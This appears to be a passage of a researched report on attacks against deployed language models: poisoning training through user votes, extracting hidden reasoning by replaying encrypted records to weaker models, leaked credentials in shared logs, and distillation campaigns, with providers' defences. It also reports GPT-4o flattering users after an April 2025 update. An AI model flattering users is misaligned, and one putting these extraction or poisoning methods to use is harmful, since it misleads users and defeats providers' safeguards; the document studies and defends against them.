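An attacker can influence the next version more directly if the provider trains on users' votes. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues studied what a user could do with only a text box and thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025). The user can't add a sentence to the training data, because the model writes every answer, but can prompt the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and then reward the false one.

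The even odds matter because the user can't reward a false statement that the model never writes, and rewarding one that it always writes changes nothing. In a simple mathematical model, a vote raises an answer's log-odds in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the answer appears. The user can vote for the answer only when it appears, so the expected effect of each attempt is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at even odds but about 0.01 for an answer that appears once in a hundred tries, so even odds make each attempt about 25 times as effective. GPT-5 gave the planted answer 43 per cent of the time in the team's trials, so the first step also works on a large commercial model.

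For the training itself, Hillel and colleagues used open models with 7 billion parameters, and reported mainly on one called Zephyr. Their main training method, KTO, turns each vote into a loss:

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and r is the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since training began. The term z is the model's overall drift, β is a scale factor, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Reducing the loss makes upvoted answers more probable and downvoted ones less probable.

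The standard training set had 2,000 examples, of which 10 per cent were malicious votes and the rest ordinary feedback. The table shows how often the model gave the planted answer.

| What the attacker planted | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 5% | 65% | Almost never |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Almost never |
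| Insecure code | not given | 53% | 60% |

General knowledge scores hardly changed, so a routine benchmark would not have revealed the attack. Adding honest feedback did little to weaken it. When the team mixed 100 malicious examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false answer 73 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of malicious votes matters more than their share. They suggest this is because the malicious votes all shift the model in the same direction, while ordinary votes concern other things and don't counteract them.

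The results on open questions weaken the case considerably. When the model wasn't given two options, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were malicious, it gave planted answers only 16 per cent of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant, probably because the model had already learned the insecure pattern and the attack only had to make it more likely. Results were also poor with DPO, another common training method, at 11 per cent for multiple choice and 5 per cent for open questions. These figures don't support Hillel and colleagues' claim that the effects are comparable to KTO's.

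It's also unclear how far the results extend to a large provider. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in a thousand of them voted once, 100 malicious votes would make up 0.02 per cent of the total, one-fiftieth of the share in the study. Nobody has shown that the attack works at that scale, or against whatever checks a commercial provider applies.

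### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' votes do affect production models, as an episode at OpenAI shows. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

In the last stage of training, the model writes several answers, and a set of reward signals scores them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then favours the answers with the highest combined score. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but invented figures show what such an addition can do:

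| Answer | Main signal | User votes | Combined score, votes count 10% | Combined score, votes count 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Raising the weight on user votes makes training favour the flattering answer over the frank one, although neither answer has changed. OpenAI believes the update weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It doesn't blame the votes alone, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

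GPT-4o's users weren't attacking it. They voted honestly for answers they liked, and the combined effect was still harmful, so the episode doesn't show that one person could plant a particular claim. It also points to a protection that Hillel and colleagues' experiments lacked. A provider that also scores answers for correctness would mark down a false statement however many votes it got, as long as the checker detected that it was false.

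OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's rules for model behaviour had a section against flattery. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

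### Checks before and after release

OpenAI tests a new version on fixed sets of questions, has experts talk to it, and runs safety evaluations that can block the release. It then tries it on a small number of users. After the April update, the company promised to add tests for flattery, to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, and to announce even subtle changes. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early.

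A provider can replay known jailbreaks as a regression test, but one attempt at each isn't enough. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* scored ten answers to each prompt, and for nearly one prompt in five the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. If a jailbreak works one time in five, a single replay will miss it 80 per cent of the time, and ten replays will miss it about 11 per cent of the time. The provider also has to rerun the attack methods on the new version, because the robustness flips that Angioni and colleagues counted may appear only with newly made inputs.

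Less is public about how providers filter feedback. OpenAI's account describes weighing votes against other signals but doesn't mention screening them for malice. A provider could limit how many votes it uses from one account. It could also ignore votes on answers whose wording the user supplied, which would remove most of the votes in the attack that Hillel and colleagues describe, along with some honest ones.

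Sheng and Lu suggest sending risky inputs back to the old version. This could prevent some ordinary errors, but it keeps the old version and its weaknesses in service. A full rollback also brings back these weaknesses, so any attack that worked on the previous version works again. A gradual release limits how many people a bad version reaches, but outsiders may be able to query both versions while it is under way.

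A rollback gives outsiders another pair of versions to compare. According to Fortune, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted GPT-4o's hidden instructions while an update was making the model flatter users and again after the rollback, and compared the two sets to look for the wording that had caused the flattery.

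## Newer models' hidden reasoning exposed through older models

When a provider serves several versions of a model at once, a customer can start a conversation with one and continue it with another. The second model then needs the first model's work, including its reasoning record. In 2026 this handover proved to be a security weakness because providers were letting poorly protected models read the hidden reasoning of better protected ones.

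### Why customers hold records they can't read

A reasoning record usually contains much more than the answer, such as intermediate results, abandoned ideas and details from the user's files. This makes it valuable to competitors as training data. Anthropic returns at most a summary of the reasoning, which many models omit by default, and charges for the reasoning either way.

The model still needs the record of its reasoning when the conversation continues. Without it, a model that had used 10,000 tokens to work out how a program fits together would have to start again when the user asked for a second change. Storing every record would be a burden for the provider, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send each record to the customer encrypted, and the customer's software returns it with the next message. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) explains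 that the encryption keeps the text secret and lets the provider reject an altered record.

But this protects the record only while it is outside the provider's systems. When the record comes back, the provider decrypts it and gives the text to a model. After that, the text stays secret only if no one can get the model to repeat it.

In May 2026 Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, published an analysis showing that a record also worked outside the conversation it came from. Panfilov and colleagues reported in August that records also worked for other users and, in many cases, for other models from the same provider. Each provider seemed to be using a single key for all its records. Letting records work across models had a legitimate use, since a customer could switch to a cheaper model halfway through a task without losing the reasoning so far. However, the strongest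 models had been trained extensively not to reveal their reasoning, while weaker models from the same provider often had not, and the researchers used the weaker models to recover the stronger models' hidden reasoning.

All three providers were affected, though not equally. In July 2026 every Gemini model tested could use the records of every other. The Claude models could also use one another's records, except that Fable 5's records worked only with Fable 5. At OpenAI, the GPT-5.6 models could use one another's records and those of earlier generations, but the earlier models couldn't use GPT-5.6 records. OpenAI's exposure therefore came from a small model released alongside the large one, so retiring old versions would not have removed it.

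Panfilov and colleagues had no original records to check the recovered text against, so they compared its length in tokens with the number of reasoning tokens the provider had billed. On 120 programming problems, the two counts were usually close. This is good evidence that little was missing, but, as they acknowledge, it can't show that every word was right.

They told the providers before publishing. According to a commentary by weijinresearch, the paper's timeline also has Green informing OpenAI and Anthropic.

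### Secrets in shared records

Developers often publish logs of their work with AI coding tools, for example to report a bug or show how they built something. These logs can include encrypted reasoning records, which look like meaningless strings of characters. Panfilov and colleagues collected 315,320 of these records from public repositories and decoded them. They found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, or about one item for every 570 records. Items from genuine user sessions included 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses.

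The rate is low, but a single working password can do a lot of harm, and the people affected had no way to check. Some had removed private details from the readable part of a log without knowing that the encrypted part also contained them. In other cases, the user had never typed the information in that conversation, and the model had brought it in from its memory of earlier conversations.

The paper describes two further dangers. A model may work through hazardous details in its reasoning before refusing a harmful request in its visible answer, so anyone who reads the record gets some of what the model withheld. An attacker could also hide malicious instructions inside an encrypted record and publish it in a log for someone else's software to load.

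### Limits on who can read a record

Anthropic has restricted which models can read a record, which conversation it can appear in and which account can send it. Anthropic made most of these changes in the autumn of 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*.

The limit on models works in one direction. Since September 1, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, earlier models have been unable to read those two models' records, but both can read earlier models' records. Suppose a provider has a weak, a medium and a strong model. If each can read every record, there are nine combinations of writer and reader, and the strong model's reasoning is protected only as well as the weak model protects it. If each can read only its own records and those of weaker models, there are six combinations, and only the strong model can read its own records.

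When a customer moves a conversation from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5, the API leaves out the reasoning that Opus 5.5 is not allowed to read, and Opus 5.5 answers without it. The reasoning is available again if the customer returns to Fable 5.2. Anthropic's developer guide, *Preserved thinking*, shows that older models also cannot read the reasoning of Opus 5, which was released in July. But Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and earlier Claude models can still read each other's reasoning.

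Users could also get Claude to print its reasoning by editing the conversation before a record, according to an Anthropic help article with the same title as the guide. To address this, the API's context check now verifies that the system prompt, the list of tools and all earlier messages are the same as when the model wrote the record.

One way to build such a check is with a hash, a short code calculated from a text, which changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The provider could calculate a hash of the conversation so far and seal it inside the encrypted record. When the record comes back, the provider would recalculate the hash from the conversation that came with it and compare the two. (Anthropic may do it differently. As of July, Panfilov and colleagues could find no provider that had described its encryption in detail.)

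Under the third restriction, a record works only for the account that created it or a linked account, such as another in the same organisation. If any other account sends the record, the API drops it without returning an error. This keeps people from reading the reasoning in someone else's published log and makes it harder for a banned customer to keep using saved records under a new name.

| Claude model | Release in 2026 | Accounts subject to the context check | Record works only for its own account |
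|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | September 1 | New | No |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22 | New | No |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 | New | Yes |
| Haiku 5.5 | October 7 | New | Yes |
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | All | Yes |

"New" accounts are those created on or after August 31, 2026. Anthropic started with them because it saw the most copying among them, and because the check can break existing software. This is a sensible way to introduce the change, but it left established accounts free to edit the context on four of the models.

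None of this helps someone who published a log from an older model, because the account restriction doesn't cover those records. Anthropic advises developers who remove a secret from a conversation to delete every reasoning record after the secret first appears. The same precaution makes sense before publishing a log.

A provider could avoid most of these complications by keeping the reasoning on its own servers. Since November 2, Anthropic has offered a trial feature that stores the conversation for up to an hour after its last use, though the company introduced the feature to make requests smaller and faster.

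### OpenAI's two accounts

OpenAI described a real attempt to extract its models' reasoning in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026. The earliest activity it found was in the first week of July, about a month before the paper by Panfilov and colleagues appeared. The operators manipulated their interactions with the models until the models revealed the protected reasoning. They did not break the encryption or get into a database of conversations. Keeping the research secret would not have prevented this campaign, since it began before the paper appeared.

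OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* followed on November 20 and set out defences ranging from model training to the investigation of whole campaigns. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes two of them. If a customer edits an earlier message, the API drops the reasoning that came after it, much as Anthropic's can. OpenAI also scans what its models send to outside tools for reasoning.

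### What the companies measured

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on October 12, says that "early evidence" points to a fall of around 90 to 99 per cent in the data that distillers harvest. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the company as saying that the number of extracted reasoning tokens was 10 to 100 times lower than before, which is the same range. The estimate is rough, since a 99 per cent fall would leave only a tenth as much data as a 90 per cent fall. Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects, so the true fall would be smaller if some distillers switched to methods it doesn't recognise.

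OpenAI measured how often its own test attacks extracted hidden reasoning. For reasoning from earlier requests in a conversation, the success rate fell from 54.0 per cent with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), an automatically generated news summary, the rate for reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, and OpenAI used six attacking models.

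At a success rate of 54.0 per cent, an attacker needs about two attempts for each record. At 0.2 per cent, the average is 500. For the current request, the average rises from about four to 111. An attacker who wants a single record could still get it by persisting, but a competitor who wants 100,000 would need millions of attempts, and that much activity should be hard to hide. These estimates assume that real attackers do no better than OpenAI's test attacks, which outsiders cannot easily check.

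The two companies' figures can't show whose defences are better, because Anthropic's figure depends on how many people try to extract reasoning and how soon they give up, as well as how often they succeed.

### What customers pay for it

Many ordinary programs edit earlier messages. One that runs for hours may replace old messages with a summary to save space, insert a reminder near the start, or change the model's tools halfway through. On Claude models that enforce the context check, sending an old record after such an edit now causes an error. Developers can tell the API to drop the affected records instead, but then the model may have to repeat its reasoning. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, repeating 10,000 tokens costs 40 cents. Anthropic has released ways to summarise a conversation and change tools without causing this error. It also notes that an unedited history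 is cheaper to process because the API can reuse earlier work.

On September 24, Anthropic resumed charging customers for requests that it blocks before producing any output, in three categories that include suspected attempts to extract reasoning. It chose these categories because it measures few false positives in them. Attackers therefore pay for failed attempts, but so do innocent customers whose requests are wrongly blocked. At Fable 5.2's prices, such a request with 100,000 input tokens would cost 80 cents.

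The loss of visibility is harder to measure. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna (2026) describes searching his session logs for the reasoning behind an AI coding agent's actions and finding only encrypted text. He warns other developers not to promise anyone an audit trail based on such logs. O'Shei makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, arguing that customers pay for the reasoning and that it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, even if it isn't always reliable. Both object mainly to hiding the reasoning at all, which providers did before they made the repairs. A summary may be enough to follow what an agent is doing, but customers can't check it against the original reasoning.

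### Whether hiding reasoning prevents copying

Hiding the reasoning is worth these drawbacks only if it makes a model harder to copy. Anthropic trained one student model on full reasoning and another on summarised reasoning. On a coding test, the first scored 80.4 per cent and the second 71.8 per cent. Training on full reasoning gave a real advantage, with about 30 per cent fewer failed problems, but the student trained on summaries was not far behind.

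In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that tests run immediately after distillation overstate how well defenses against it work. A serious competitor would probably follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. They found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked better than either alone.

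Reinforcement learning, like training on users' votes, can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. If distillation raises a student model's chance of solving a certain kind of problem from zero to 5 per cent, 16 attempts will include at least one success 56 per cent of the time, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes. Distillation data therefore only has to be good enough for the student to succeed sometimes.

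Javaheri and colleagues first tried this on a defence that alters a teacher's output to make it worse training material. The defence seemed to work right after distillation. After reinforcement learning, however, students trained on mildly altered output had almost caught up with those trained on normal output, even though the alteration had cut the teacher's performance by 30 per cent. Only the most severe setting did lasting damage to the student, and it cut the teacher's performance by 86 per cent, so nobody would want to use such a model.

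The researchers then turned to summaries of the teacher's reasoning, using a small open model to expand each one into a plausible full record. The expanded record doesn't have to match what the teacher wrote, as long as it is about as useful for training. With an open teacher, whose full reasoning they had, the expanded summaries led to gains similar to those from the original reasoning after reinforcement learning. The researchers also used the method to copy reasoning ability from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. All three companies agreed to the publication.

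The paper appeared in September 2026, but the models in its experiments are older than the repairs. Anthropic's context check and account restriction don't apply to Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's figure of 0.2 per cent is for a model released in November. The experiments therefore can't show whether the repairs work. But the method uses the summaries and answers that the companies give to paying customers and doesn't need the encrypted records, so closing off those records would not stop it.

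OpenAI's own comparison got a different result. O'Shei reports that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and that those given exact reasoning still did better than those given summaries after some reinforcement learning. Both results may be right. OpenAI's reinforcement learning was "lightweight" and may have been too little to close the gap. Javaheri and colleagues applied reinforcement learning only to students with up to 3 billion parameters and tested them on mathematics, where a short hint can be enough to reconstruct a solution. Long security tasks may depend more on details that a summary leaves out.

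A later experiment comes closer to that kind of work. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained student models on a teacher model's actions, such as the commands it issued, and left the reasoning blank. They used AppWorld, which tests how well a model completes everyday tasks in simulated apps. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

| What the student learned from | Tasks completed |
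|---|---|
| No teacher | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B's actions | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-27B's actions and short summaries of its reasoning | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna's visible outputs and the summaries from OpenAI's API | 48% |

With GPT-5.6 Luna as the teacher, the same student also improved from 3 to 28 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs to fix. The student was still a weak model, and these results don't show how much better it would have been with the full reasoning. But an outsider could get this improvement without extracting anything hidden.

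This evidence suggests that hiding the reasoning makes copying less efficient, perhaps considerably so for long and technical tasks, but doesn't prevent it. The summaries seem to be the largest remaining leak, since adding them to Qwen3.6-27B's actions nearly doubled the student's score. A provider could withhold them too, but customers would lose their only remaining view of the reasoning. It can't withhold the answers and actions, because customers pay for them. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, where leaving out steps would hinder a copier but also spoil the proof for a researcher. They expect more from defences that examine many requests together, because a single request from a copier can look exactly like anyone else's.

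## Large-scale copying that follows each new release

A company that trains its model on answers from a competitor's model needs many answers, and has reason to collect more whenever the competitor releases a better model. In 2026, American AI companies and government agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this through thousands of accounts at once.

### The campaigns Anthropic reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 700 per account.

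DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, with over 150,000 exchanges, and targeted Claude's reasoning across many kinds of task. DeepSeek also had Claude write uncontroversial alternatives to politically sensitive questions and grade answers against a marking scheme, which provides a reward signal for reinforcement learning. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, used over 3.4 million exchanges to target Claude's skill at coding, data analysis, computer vision and operating software tools.

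MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total, with over 13 million exchanges on coding and tool use. Anthropic discovered this campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic reported further campaigns in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September. The table combines the two accounts.

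| Company | Exchanges, February account | Exchanges, September account | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | not given | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
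| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The periods in the table differ too much to rank the companies by it. In two weeks of July, DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

The counts also overstate how much training data the companies gained. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training, but Anthropic doesn't say what share. The forwarding also sent customers' data to a company they hadn't chosen. One request that DeepSeek forwarded contained working passwords for a Russian government database.

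### Why each release renews the value of access

A copier learns most from correct answers to problems its own model gets wrong. Suppose its model solves 600 of 1,000 programming tasks, the old version of the target solves the same 600 plus 50 more, and the new version solves the same 600 plus 200 more. The copier then needs 20 requests for each useful answer from the old version, but only five from the new one. Once it has the 50 answers, it has little reason to keep querying the old version on the same tasks.

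Switching to the new version takes little work because the copier already has the accounts, the prompts and the software for grading answers. It may only need to change the model's name in each request. That makes MiniMax's switch within 24 hours less surprising, and a provider can't count on having time to finish its defences after a release.

A copier doesn't need long-term access to a model, because it can keep the answers and train on them for years after the provider has closed its account. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because it gets repeated use out of one expensive query, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

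The newest version isn't always the best target, however. Zhipu tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to another American company's leading model and to the older Claude Opus 4.6, because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. They used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the other model's answers, so an old version can still be useful to copiers when it is no longer worth imitating.

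A developer can keep copying a hosted model as both release new versions. Anthropic says that Alibaba extracted reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and used it for its own Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer.

### The agencies' list of versions

On September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint cybersecurity advisory accusing the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. They also listed the models that each company had drawn on. The table gives a selection for four of the companies.

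| Company | American versions it drew on | Model it trained |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5; GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5; Grok 4 | R1, V3 |
| Moonshot | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Fable 5; GPT-4o and GPT-5; Gemini 2.5 | Kimi K2, K3 |
| MiniMax | Claude Sonnet 4; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | M2 |
| StepFun | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5; GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Step 4 |

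The list fits the pattern of companies moving to each new release, but some of its details are doubtful. The agencies say that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the listed Claude versions, so it could not have been trained on their output. Later updates to V3 could have been trained on output from some of the listed models, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not come out until August and September 2025.

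Moonshot's full list also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so using it required no deception. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, but Anthropic's September account doesn't support this. It mentions one distillation case involving Fable or the related Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's.

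In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported extraction attempts by a wider group of copiers: researchers and private companies around the world. In one campaign of over 100,000 prompts, the attackers told Gemini to write its reasoning in the user's language. The range of questions suggested they wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning.

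### What the evidence establishes

The best-documented cases of distillation are those that Chinese researchers have described themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other records. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described a more systematic method that used training material from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. These papers show that Chinese developers trained models on answers from American models, but not that they used false accounts or collected millions of exchanges.

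Outsiders can't inspect the records behind the larger claims. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which accompanies an October 2026 report by the American think tank SCSP, cautions that the counts are allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, and it used the campaigns in its February post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. But it has given specific grounds for its attributions, and Google and OpenAI report similar activity. It seems very likely that large-scale copying took place, but the exact totals and each company's role are less certain.

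The agencies' statement that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns is even weaker. AsiaOne reports that the government documents Reuters reviewed encourage distillation but don't instruct companies to distil American models.

Chinese officials have rejected the accusations. The Chinese embassy called an earlier White House memo on the subject "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In talks with American officials in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the regulators were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned in September of "countermeasures"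 if the United States tried to constrain its AI models. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters. SCSP mentions a denial from Alibaba, but it concerns a separate allegation about supplying processors.

The Chinese officials are right that distillation is standard, and Anthropic says the same about companies distilling their own models. Distillation isn't illegal in itself. The dispute is about permission, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to train competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access in China.

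### How much copying explains

A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. The NSA, CISA and FBI similarly called it the "critical core" of the six companies' development. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

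Benchmark scores can't show whether distillation helped Chinese models catch up. On an index that combines more than 50 tests, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The gap narrowed most sharply before the campaigns that Anthropic counted, and it widened during a year when the agencies say several companies were distilling. But American models were also improving, and nobody knows how far behind the Chinese ones would have been without distillation. SCSP itself concludes that the narrowing doesn't prove distillation was the cause.

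Training the same model with and without the copied answers would provide better evidence. In the experiments on small models described earlier, students gained a great deal from a stronger teacher. Getting similar results for a large commercial model would require its developer's cooperation.

Heavy reliance on copying may also be a weakness. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Shanghai researchers similarly warned in their paper that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Such a developer would have to copy each new release to keep up.

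### Recognising a campaign

A copier may send the same kind of request as any ordinary business. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it, all testing the same narrow skill.

A provider needs more than one sign to identify copiers' accounts reliably. Suppose, for example, that one account in 1,000 belongs to a copier, and that a certain style of prompt appears in half of the copiers' accounts and 1 per cent of the others. If the provider banned every account that used this style, only about 5 per cent of the banned accounts would belong to copiers. Now suppose that half of the copiers' accounts also share a payment card with many other accounts, while only one ordinary account in 1,000 does.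 If the two signs are independent, an account with both has about a 96 per cent chance of belonging to a copier.

The links Anthropic used in February included internet addresses, payment methods and request timing. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns, suggesting that a program was dividing the work among them. Anthropic used request metadata to trace activity to particular DeepSeek researchers, and also matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own services.

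Copiers can make these patterns harder to find by buying access from resellers, which the agencies and Anthropic call "transfer stations". One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Copiers can also avoid repetitive requests by forwarding their own customers' questions. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account. Alibaba's campaign averaged around 850 a day per account at its peak.

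A developer can buy other people's conversations with the model instead of querying it. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect them. The provider sees requests from real users, who may not know that someone is keeping the answers. This is probably the hardest method to block, because the buyer doesn't need an account.

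Searching for patterns also requires the provider to keep customers' requests for a while, so a company that wants its provider to keep nothing can't use a model that depends on this safeguard. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic stores that model's prompts and answers for up to 30 days to run its safety classifiers, and for up to two years if it flags a violation. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 because of this storage.

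### Limiting who can query a model

Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Resellers get around this restriction with foreign addresses, false identities and stolen payment cards. Some also use API keys stolen from legitimate customers, whose identities the provider has checked.

Anthropic asks users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, because checking everyone would burden ordinary users. It bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened the checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which copiers had often exploited. A copier needs new identities as well as new email addresses to get past these checks.

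Usage caps do less to limit copying when it is spread across many accounts. A cap of 100 exchanges a day would have cut the usage of each of Alibaba's busiest accounts by almost nine-tenths. But Anthropic had earlier linked Alibaba to almost 25,000 accounts, which could still make about 2.5 million exchanges a day under that cap. The cap would also restrict many legitimate programmers, but not Moonshot's forwarding accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI instead advise companies to look for unusual usage, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum or subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could produce. Chinese developers had bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams to save money.

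Banning accounts one at a time doesn't stop an organised copier. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together.

Companies are more likely to find the whole group if they share what they know. Zhipu, for example, collected solutions from one American company's model and had Claude grade them, so each company saw only half of the operation. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. In April the White House announced plans to pass on information about distillation attempts and help companies coordinate, according to ASIS International. Sharing works best for details that a copier can't easily replace, since an internet address may be out of date within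 days.

### Altering the answers

The agencies' most contentious recommendation is to alter responses subtly when a company suspects malicious distillation. A banned copier knows that it has to open another account, but one that gets worse answers may keep collecting them and train its model on poor material. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google already has real-time defences that "can degrade student model performance", but doesn't describe how they work.

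A change large enough to harm the copier's model is usually large enough for the copier to notice. Suppose a model normally answers 90 per cent of a set of maths problems correctly, and the provider lowers this to 75 per cent for suspected copiers. A copier who sends 100 problems with known answers would see a fall of about five standard errors. Detecting a fall to 88 per cent at two standard errors would take about 900 problems, but a fall that small would also do much less damage.

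The agencies report that copiers already use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to look for such defences. Copiers can also run the programs they collect and throw away those that fail. Even when copiers don't detect altered answers, the harm may not last, since Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning removed most of the harm from mildly altered ones.

Altered answers might work best just after a release, when a copier doesn't yet know how well the new version should perform. A commenter on the June 2026 essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* made this point about someone who had never seen the model at full strength. The advantage would probably be brief, because the copier could compare its results with published benchmark scores or with answers from an account the provider didn't suspect.

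### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

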